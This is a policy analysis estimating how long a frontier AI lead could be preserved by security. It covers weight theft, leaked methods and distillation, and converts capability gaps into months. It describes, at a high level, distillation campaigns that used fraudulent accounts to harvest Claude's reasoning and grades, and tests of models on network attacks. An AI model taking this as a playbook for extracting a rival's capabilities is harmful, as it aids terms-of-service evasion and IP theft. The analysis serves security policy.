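# Estimates of How Many Months of Frontier AI Lead Security and Secrecy Could Preserve

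## What a lead consists of and how it leaks

A handful of US companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the most capable AI models. Other developers, most of them Chinese, reach the same capabilities some months later. A frontier developer, or leader, is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A follower is a company that gets there later. The lead is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has today.

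Followers close part of the gap with their own chips and researchers, and the rest by drawing on the leader's work. They get that work through theft, through staff who change employers, and through the outputs that anyone with an account can get from the leader's products. The number of months that better security and stricter secrecy could add depends on how much each of these sources helps followers catch up.

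### Making a frontier model

A model is a file of numbers called weights. Each weight is the strength of one connection in a neural network, which consists of connected layers of simple processing nodes. Training software sets the weights by running many examples through the network and adjusting them slightly whenever the output is wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. Pre-training then uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months to produce a base model containing a broad range of information. In post-training, developers make the base model useful by training it further on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The reward may come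 from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

Post-training takes less computing power than pre-training but much more labor. According to the same report, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used, and less from model size. This shift matters for leaks because post-training is where a follower can most cheaply use a rival's techniques and outputs.

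Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the final training run accounts for only part of that. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The company reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the last training run of its V3 model, which left out earlier research and trial experiments. Outside analysts put its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. Much of a developer's spending goes toward finding out what works, and a follower who already knows can skip some of the failed attempts.

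To match a frontier model independently, a follower needs chips, data, methods, and people who can make the methods work at scale. The value of a leak depends on which of these it replaces.

### Weights, insights and outputs

The most complete leak is a copy of the weights. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, calls the models the companies' crown jewels. The weights file for one of today's leading models is probably several terabytes, so copying it out of a company's network is "non-trivial but possible". A thief would still need enough chips to run the model, but would get its capabilities without the research team, the months of work or the training costs, and could modify the model or build on it.

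Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, lists several thefts from AI companies and their suppliers, but none of frontier weights. The nearest lawful equivalent to stealing weights is downloading an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. This gives them roughly the same starting point a weight thief would have, a finished model that somebody else paid to train.

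Algorithmic insights are the second channel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define them as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They sort them by whether they apply to network design, pre-training, post-training, or running the finished model faster and getting better answers from it. Toner notes that such a secret may be only a sentence or a few sentences in an internal document or chat message, and that researchers often carry these secrets between companies and countries when they change jobs. Secrets can also be stolen. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and extracted proprietary information about how the company develops its technology.

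A follower who obtains an insight has a method but nothing to run right away. In their RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method in which people judge a model's answers and training then favors the kind they prefer. If a rival had obtained the core of the technique before its inventors published it, the rival would have had no new model, but it could have made every language model it trained from then on much more usable. Because this advantage would have compounded from one generation to the next, they consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single model. The argument holds only for a thief with the computing power, data and engineers to use the insight, and only until others discover it independently, which may take weeks or years.

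The remaining channel is the leader's own product. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, such as Google's Gemini Flash models. Distillation is contested when it uses a rival's model without permission, usually through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on its developer's servers.

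Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed account of distillation in practice. The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. DeepSeek accounted for only a little over 150,000 of these exchanges, but its requests illustrate what distillers want. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a completed answer. Many such replies together can be used to train another model to reason the same way. Other requests had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could serve as the reward signal in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

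Anthropic is an interested party, since it sells the model in question and has long supported export controls on chips, which it says these campaigns help Chinese companies get around. But US security agencies have also named six China-based firms that they say distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). There is also evidence from the Chinese side in Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026), which is based on a review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal; the US companies allege a breach of their terms of service.

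Such a campaign gives the follower a large set of worked answers, some of them graded. Toner stresses that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale. It lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of training, but the developer must still run the rest of the process itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs an existing teacher model, though it can spread capabilities quickly once somebody has them.

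Each of the three channels presents a defender with a different problem. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers. Insights are in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and researchers need them to do their jobs. The company sells its outputs, so it would have to stop doing business to close that channel completely.

Stealing training data is most similar in effect to distillation, since the thief gets examples to train on, though it fits none of the three exactly. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading US developers. Toner judges that much of the data could help to train advanced models.

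### What the follower has of its own

tilmanr and Schaeffer's *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026) splits the capability of Chinese models into a homegrown part (domestic computing power, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part is substantial. Toner warns against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese advances rest solely on theft, and describes the country's AI scientists and engineers as genuinely innovative.

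The followers are weakest in chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that in a single year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Scarcity has pushed companies with fewer chips to get more from each one, and Epoch AI says this efficiency helped DeepSeek come close to OpenAI, at least on some benchmarks, with a fraction of the training compute.

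Some of a follower's computing power comes from abroad, however. In tilmanr and Schaeffer's scheme, the US-derived part includes smuggled chips as well as distillation and espionage. Some companies also pre-train on machines rented from specialized computing providers, and those machines may be in another country. Either route can shorten the lead, and a US developer could lock down its weights, offices and API without affecting either. The remedies are export enforcement and checks on who is renting, which are up to governments, chip sellers and cloud companies. An estimate therefore overstates the benefit of information security if it includes the months a follower gains from smuggled or rented chips.

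Anthropic argues that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, so a chip shortage limits how much a follower can gain from the answers it collects. Making use of insights also takes chips, as does running many copies of a model from stolen weights. Chip designs can also be stolen. Linwei Ding, who was convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files from Google, had copied a good deal about the company's AI chips. But as Toner points out, such designs are of limited use without access to a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs nearly all of those.

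Two further items on tilmanr and Schaeffer's list involve no secrets, so even a perfect defense of weights and insights would not stop them. Chinese developers buy reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train, and their engineers get "uplift" from using US models as working tools.

### The question in exact form

One way to measure how much a channel matters is to estimate how much longer the lead would be, at a stated date, if that channel had closed at some earlier date. Write *L* for the lead at the stated date with the channels as they are, and *L\** for the lead at the same date with one channel closed. Closing the channel then adds *L\** − *L* months to the lead. This is more useful than estimating what percentage of China's progress comes from the United States, because nobody can check that percentage and it does not show how much lead any particular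 defense would preserve.

To use invented numbers, suppose a follower is now where the leader was eight months ago. If the follower had lost access to the leader's outputs a year ago, it would now be where the leader was ten months ago. Cutting off access would have added two months to the lead.

Both dates matter because a follower keeps what it has already learned, so closing a channel does not immediately lengthen the lead. Even if the follower stopped improving on the day of closure, the lead would grow by only one month for each month that passed. An estimate of "six months" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how long the channel has been closed.

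Insights and outputs leak more or less continuously, whereas weights leak in a single theft, if at all. Guarding the weights may preserve nearly all of the lead if someone would otherwise have stolen them between the two dates, but it adds nothing if no one would have. The value of weight security is therefore the loss a theft would cause, multiplied by the probability that one would otherwise occur, and that probability is very hard to know.

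The benefits of closing each leak also can't be added together. Stolen weights reveal some of the insights that went into them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe. A thief with enough chips can also run the stolen model privately and train other models on its outputs, without an account that could be banned. A follower cut off from one source will presumably rely more on the others.

The larger difficulty is that nobody has observed the world *L\** describes. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a US think tank that takes the threat seriously, concedes that benchmark scores alone cannot separate a follower's own progress from its gains through distillation, so people fall back on their priors. Anthropic writes that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from US models. Toner, looking at the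 public evidence two months later, found it unclear how much distillation contributes and thought it unlikely to be the main factor. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to settle how much it contributes before they restrict anything. Counts of exchanges and accounts, however large, show how hard the followers tried to distill US models but not how much slower their progress would have been otherwise.

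### Why the months matter, and to whom

A leader can keep a longer lead for its commercial or military value, or use it to slow down for a while and make its systems safer and more secure. Both plans assume that the lead is real. Parrack calls the US lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can eliminate most of it overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying secrets. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, similarly argues that if a foreign state stole a model able to do AI research on its own, the US developers would have no lead left to use for safety when they most needed it.

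Parrack holds that the real US advantage is computing power, which is worth years, while the research lead is worth only a few months. That is a reason to doubt that the research lead is the right thing to guard, but leaks still matter because stolen weights and insights let a rival do more with its smaller stock of chips.

Most published estimates concern the United States and China, but a leader also has followers in its own country. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI as never far behind Anthropic in programming tools, and roughly level by the time of its GPT-5.5 model. Knowledge is likely to leak between such companies through hiring, which defenses designed to keep out a foreign intelligence service may do little to stop. Leaders may also learn from followers. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports a claim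 by China's commerce ministry that many US companies have distilled Chinese models. If that is right, some of what a US leader knows came from the companies behind it, and blocking all leaks in both directions would slow the leader a little too.

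## How the lead is measured in months

In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) gave several models the same programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81% of them, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro solved 74%. Nobody can tell from these scores alone whether the gap of seven percentage points amounts to three weeks or most of a year. Converting scores into months requires a common scale for all the models and a record of when the leading models reached each point on it.

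### Putting every model on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. The research organization Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

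The statistics come from item response theory, a method for comparing students and exam questions. Each model gets one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. In scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and the slope is how sharply scores respond to a change in capability. The expected score is then:

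score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 145 would score 50%, a model at 150 would score 73%, and a model at 165 would score 98%. In practice only the scores are known, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests. Epoch AI requires scores on at least four benchmarks for each model.

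The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Since September 2024 the best available score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. New test results change the whole fit, so a model's score can change even when the model hasn't. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in Epoch AI's December 2025 data and 146.5 in its May 2026 data. At 14 points a year, that revision equals more than a month and a half of progress.

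The curve's shape also means that the same gap in percent can represent very different gaps in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) put the performance gap between the top Chinese and US models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. On the invented benchmark above, at the frontier's usual speed, going from 73% to 76% takes about three weeks, while going from 95% to 98% takes about four months.

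### From the scale to the calendar

Epoch AI calculates the US lead over China for each day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and finds the last date on which the best US model was no better, counting models within one ECI point of each other as equal. The lead is the time since that date.

For example, the best Chinese models in December 2025 by Epoch AI's own scores were two from Alibaba's Qwen series, at about 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had raised the US frontier to 146.8, more than a point higher, on April 16, 2025, so the lead on December 16 was eight months.

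Without a new Chinese model, the lead would have reached nine months by mid-January, whatever the US companies did in the meantime. A lead measured this way grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, blames this pattern for much bad commentary, since China seems to "catch up" with every major Chinese release.

Two accurate measurements of the same lead can differ. Epoch AI averages the lead over every day in a period. Many other estimates compare the release date of a follower's new model with that of the US model it matches, which measures the lead at its lowest point. If a follower released a model every four months, and each was six months behind on its release day, the lead would grow from six months to ten before the next release. The release-day figure would be six months and the daily average would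 be eight.

All of these are backward-looking gaps, since they start from what the follower can do today. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. If the follower trails by *d* points, and the leader steadily gains *a* points per month while the follower steadily gains *b*, the backward-looking gap is *d*/*a* months and the forward-looking gap is *d*/*b* months. The forward-looking gap is therefore longer when the follower improves more slowly than the leader. A sudden jump by the leader also lengthens the forward-looking gap but leaves the backward-looking gap unchanged.

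A forward-looking gap is an uncertain forecast. It usually extends the follower's recent trend, which reflects progress made while all the leakage channels were open.

### The measured gaps

Epoch AI's day-by-day method gives an average US lead over China of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The lead peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4, released in March 2023.

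A newer Epoch AI analysis compares open-weight models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with US ones. The two gaps are similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US ones are closed. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed one. When Epoch AI launched the index, it roughly estimated that five points corresponded to a doubling in the length of the software tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, so eight points is a substantial difference.

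The four-month estimate depends heavily on what counts as a match. Epoch AI refitted the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of those fits. This test favors the open model, especially when the scores are uncertain. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average gap grew to six months. A cruder conversion, which divides the gap in points by the yearly rate of progress, gives a longer lead. For example, a gap of 8 points at 14 points a year is almost seven months.

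Epoch AI compares the four-month estimate for 2026 with its earlier estimate for open-weight models, which was three months for January 2023 to October 2025. On that comparison, the gap widened slightly. Comparing the four months with the seven months for 2023 to 2025 would wrongly suggest that the lead had nearly halved.

CAISI's estimate is larger. In an evaluation published on May 1, 2026, it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI also uses item response theory, but it gives each task a difficulty and no slope, so the chance of success depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. The fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five equally weighted fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's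 odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a narrower skill, hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

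The upper end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which require a model to plan and carry out a long chain of steps. On one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises. A model may also stall because it cannot sustain a long plan rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step. But Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, thinks the difference fits a wider pattern in which open models look strong on the surface but generalize less well (*Import AI 465*).

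China Daily's 3 percent figure, from the autumn of 2026, suggests that the followers are very close. But at the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months is a possible future gap, so it does not contradict the smaller gaps measured in the spring and summer.

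### One model, several leads: Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), it was by far the largest open-weight model to date. It beat the best US models in a ranking of front-end programming by the evaluator Arena, and on the strength of Arena's results Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the lead gone. The analysis by scaling01, written in the days after the announcement, came to quite different figures depending on the index and the method:

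| Index | Method | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Nearest US models above and below K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis | Trend lines for both countries | 2.9 |
| ECI | Nearest US models above and below K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI | Trend lines for both countries | 6.1 |
| ECI, forward-looking to Mythos Preview | Moonshot's own trend | 8.6 |
| ECI, forward-looking to Mythos Preview | Trend of the best Chinese models | 11.0 |

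The lead is given as a range because companies release models weeks or months apart, and a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days (1.6 months) before it, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days (1.2 months) before it. Measuring from the lower-scoring model overstates the lead, and measuring from the higher-scoring one understates it. Trend lines avoid this choice, but they can hide a real break in the trend, and scaling01 admits that this might be unfair to K3.

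Small differences in score make a large difference to the measured lead. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model 57 points and describes that as comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, so if K3 only matched it, the lead on this index was nearly three months.

The larger difference, between one or two months and about five, comes from what each index measures. By scaling01's count, 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consists of tests of AI agents and short programming problems, which K3 is good at, and the index does not account for benchmark difficulty. K3 is much weaker at difficult mathematics. On FrontierMath, one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. The ECI gives more weight to results on harder benchmarks because they reveal more about general capability. On the ECI, K3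 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March.

The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is too precise because it reflects only the release dates of the two neighboring models. K3's score of 155.5 was preliminary, and scaling01 calculated it partly from Moonshot's own published results, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. As an illustration, on Epoch AI's scores from May, US models reached the bottom of that interval in December 2025 and the top in late April 2026. Given the uncertainty in K3's score alone, the lead could therefore be anywhere from just under three months to just over seven.

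The forward-looking figures use Mythos Preview, the strongest model Anthropic had announced by then, whose ECI scaling01 took to be about 161. If Moonshot kept to its own trend, it would reach that score on December 23, 2026. On the slower trend of the best Chinese models, the date would be March 7, 2027. The resulting gaps of 8.6 and 11 months are counted from April 7, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than three months before K3 appeared. Counted from K3's release, Moonshot would need another 5.3 months and the Chinese frontier as a whole another 7.7, so the forward-looking figures are closer to the backward-looking ECI gap than the table suggests.

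The trend lines show China overtaking the United States in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but they never cross on the ECI. Google's trend line on the Artificial Analysis index is already below that of the Chinese developers, so the US lead on that index is held by OpenAI and Anthropic.

Based on benchmarks and early users' reports, Thezvi guesses that K3 was at least four months behind the frontier and most likely six. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates the quality of K3's pre-training was about eight months behind. Its post-training was closer to the frontier, in part because of distillation. A single number for the whole model averages over stages that may be months apart.

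The only government test of K3 from that period, the joint assessment UK AISI / CAISI (2026), gives no figure in months, but it shows K3 clearly behind the best US models at hacking. K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. On a test of exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best US models did so in 20 on average. The assessment was preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score rested on that one benchmark.

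### Tuning to the test

A developer can raise its scores on well-known benchmarks without improving its model equally at other work, either by training on tasks that resemble the test or by putting most of its effort into the skills that tests reward. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If they do, the ECI understates the lead. Clark saw signs of this practice in K3.

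DeepSeek V4 Pro best shows how much the choice of tests can matter, because so many people measured it. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, CAISI found V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's own set of tests, the gap was eight months. CAISI had committed to that set in advance, so it could not pick tests on which V4 Pro did badly.

The difference comes mostly from the less familiar tests. V4 Pro scored within a few points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests and a popular set of science questions. But it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on a programming benchmark that CAISI has never published, and 46% against 79% on a mostly private set of abstract puzzles.

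Besides tuning, another possible explanation is that three of those four public tests were nearly saturated. Near the maximum score, even a large difference in capability changes the result by only a few points. CAISI also made a reasonable judgment to weight five fields equally, but a different weighting would have given a different number of months.

DeepSeek's own estimate of V4's lag is longer than its benchmark table suggests. The company's technical paper, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, puts V4 three to six months behind the best models. AISI's short hacking tasks gave a lag of five months, and its long network attack gave more than seven. The estimates for V4 therefore run from two months to eight. The low end comes from tests DeepSeek chose and the high end from tests it had less chance to prepare for, which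 is a reason to give the high end more weight.

Evaluators can also underestimate a model. AISI thinks it probably did so slightly with the open models, because it did not look for the settings that would get the most out of them. Moonshot, on the other hand, ran all of K3's published benchmarks at maximum effort, which usually means letting the model write far more text before it answers. None of the gaps above accounts for the cost of reaching a score. Including cost would make K3 look worse, since it cost more than Opus 4.8 to run on one of Artificial Analysis's tests, and GLM-5.2 look better, since it cost AISI less than half as much per task as the US model it matched.

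### Release dates and unreleased models

Analysts date a model by its release because they can see that date, but they want to know when the developer first had the capability. In principle, they can correct the measured lead by adding the time the leader held its model back before release and subtracting the time the follower held back its own. The measured lead is therefore right if both waited equally long, and too short if the leader waited longer.

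The leaders probably do wait longer to release their models. Scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month to the gap. Thezvi describes DeepSeek as releasing R1 in early 2025 as soon as it could, with known faults that it fixed later. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the public announcement, though scaling01 cautions that this may not have been exactly the same version. Counting from February would lengthen the two forward-looking gaps to about 10 and 12.4 months.

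Some models never reach the public, or reach it only in a weaker form. Epoch AI lists this as a reason its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too small, since it can score only models with enough public results. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had both finished stronger models and were holding them back because the legal position on releases was unclear.

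Unreleased models enlarge the forward-looking gap immediately, but they affect the backward-looking gap only later, when a follower reaches their level and somebody has to decide when the leader got there. K3 was nowhere near Mythos Preview, so including Mythos Preview does not change how far behind K3 was. That gap depends on when the US companies first had a model as good as K3. For the level of Mythos Preview, the leader's date could be February 24, when Anthropic's staff had it; April 7, when the company announced it; or June 9, when it released the roughly equal Fable 5 to the public. The choice can change the measured gap by up to three and a half months.

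The earliest of these dates is the most useful for questions of security, because a thief inside the company's network in March could have taken Mythos Preview even though no public index had a score for it.

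## How a leak is converted into months

The measured lead, mostly between four and eight months in 2026, already includes the effect of every leak so far. To work out what one leak contributed, an analyst has to convert the help it gave the follower into calendar time.

Researchers often measure that help in effective compute. Better methods and data reduce the number of calculations a developer needs to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. A company that trains on 100 units of compute with methods three times as efficient as before reaches the capability that would have required 300 units with the old methods.

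### A single gain

Suppose a leak multiplies a follower's effective compute by *k*, while the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year. The leak lifts the follower to a higher point on the path that the leader has already travelled. The leader needed *m* months to cover that stretch, where G^(m/12) = k, so:

m = 12 · ln(k) / ln(G)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *m* is the number of months the leak takes off the lead.

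The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, and in the same way for both companies. It also assumes that the leader's growth was steady over the period in question and that the follower immediately uses everything in the leak. Finally, it assumes that *k* counts only what the follower gains relative to the leader because, as Epoch AI points out, a technique that helps both equally does not change the gap between them.

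*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of progress in methods. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months. If only methods improve, *G* is then 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, and a threefold leak is worth 12.7 months. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, *G* is about 11.3 and the same leak is worth 5.4 months.

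Both results are correct, but 5.4 months is the relevant figure for the lead. A company with a fixed stock of chips would need 12.7 months of research at that rate to find a threefold gain. The lead is measured by the leader's actual progress, which also came from buying more chips.

### Current growth rates

The estimate of fourfold annual growth in training compute is now slightly low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year for frontier language models since 2020. The rate of improvement from methods and data is much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold a year, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's guide to the subject collects estimates from threefold to twentyfold, and its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

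As an illustration, the table applies the formula to several of these rates and three sizes of leak.

| Compute, yearly factor | Methods and data, yearly factor | *G* | Months for *k* = 2 | Months for *k* = 3 | Months for *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 12.7 | 26.6 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 11.3 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
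| 5 | 10 | 50 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 7.1 |

Uncertainty about methods matters less once compute growth is included. The eight-month halving time has a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months, so on methods alone a threefold leak could be worth 3 to 35 months. With fivefold growth in compute included, the range is 2.3 to 6.6 months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues also provide the numbers for a check that doesn't require estimating progress in methods. Their capability scale underlies the ECI but uses different units. They compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family. Models in the same generation share a training recipe but differ in compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so tripling the compute adds 0.18 units. The best available models were gaining 0.55 units a year, so tripling the compute equals 4.0 months of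 progress. The slope varied from 0.12 to 0.20 between generations, which would give 2.9 to 4.8 months. This is probably the better method because it uses the speed at which the leaders actually advanced, though it assumes that the Llama slope holds for today's much larger models.

*G* could be lower. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for algorithms, then round the result down to a deliberately conservative tenfold a year. At that rate, a threefold leak is worth 5.7 months. Growth in the largest training runs may also have slowed. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from the summer of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. That is only a doubling in about a year.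 However, two models are weak evidence, and other companies may have trained larger ones without publishing the figures.

In the long run, the supply of chips will limit training compute to slower growth. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. These developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total only until they can no longer increase their share of it. If their training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year and their methods improved threefold a year, a threefold leak would be worth 6.5 months.

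Four or five months is therefore a reasonable working value for a threefold leak, and the examples below use *G* = 15.

Two kinds of published growth rate don't belong in the formula. One is the rate of "catch-up" progress, or how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this rate at 16-fold to 60-fold a year, based on models released between 2023 and 2025. Such figures can include models that needed little compute to train because they learned from a larger model's outputs. Using them for *G* would count some of the effect of leaks as the leader's normal progress.

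The other is the falling price of using a model. Genewein and colleagues cite declines of 5-fold to 13-fold a year in the price of reaching a fixed score through an API. More efficient serving and competition between sellers contribute to that fall, but neither makes a model easier to train. One component of the price decline happens to match the training figure, so the two are easy to confuse. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, with hardware improvements removed, algorithms cut the cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score by a factor of 3.2 a year. Lower running costs help a follower serve more customers or run more copies, but they don't show how long ago the leader had the same capability.

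### How large is *k*?

The value of *k* is harder to estimate than *G*. For distillation, Epoch AI cautiously suggests a gain of several times, so a threefold leak is a reasonable example. But the same leak can have a different *k* for different followers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help more as training runs grow. One is the move to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and the other is a better balance between model size and training data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale. Followers generally have less compute than leaders, so a stolen method of this kind would be worth less to them than to the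 company that invented it.

Comparing two models doesn't give a reliable value for *k* either. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Even after controls for developer, release period and amount of compute, models near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as effectively as those near the bottom. If a Chinese model is three times as efficient as an American one, the difference may therefore come from a leak or from ordinary variation between models.

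### A difference in speed

Continuing leaks affect a follower's speed as well as its position. If all leakage channels were closed, the follower would progress at some fraction *r* of the leader's normal speed. Each month, the leader would advance by one month and the follower by *r*, so the lead would grow by 1 − *r* months. If *r* is 0.6, the lead would be 4.8 months longer after a year.

Closing the channels accounts for all of that increase only if the follower would otherwise have matched the leader's pace. If the follower was already moving at 0.9 of the leader's speed with the channels open, the lead would have grown by 1.2 months anyway, and closing them would have added the other 3.6. The gap between open and closed models widened only slightly up to mid-2026, so it is fair to assume that the follower's pace is close to the leader's while the channels are open.

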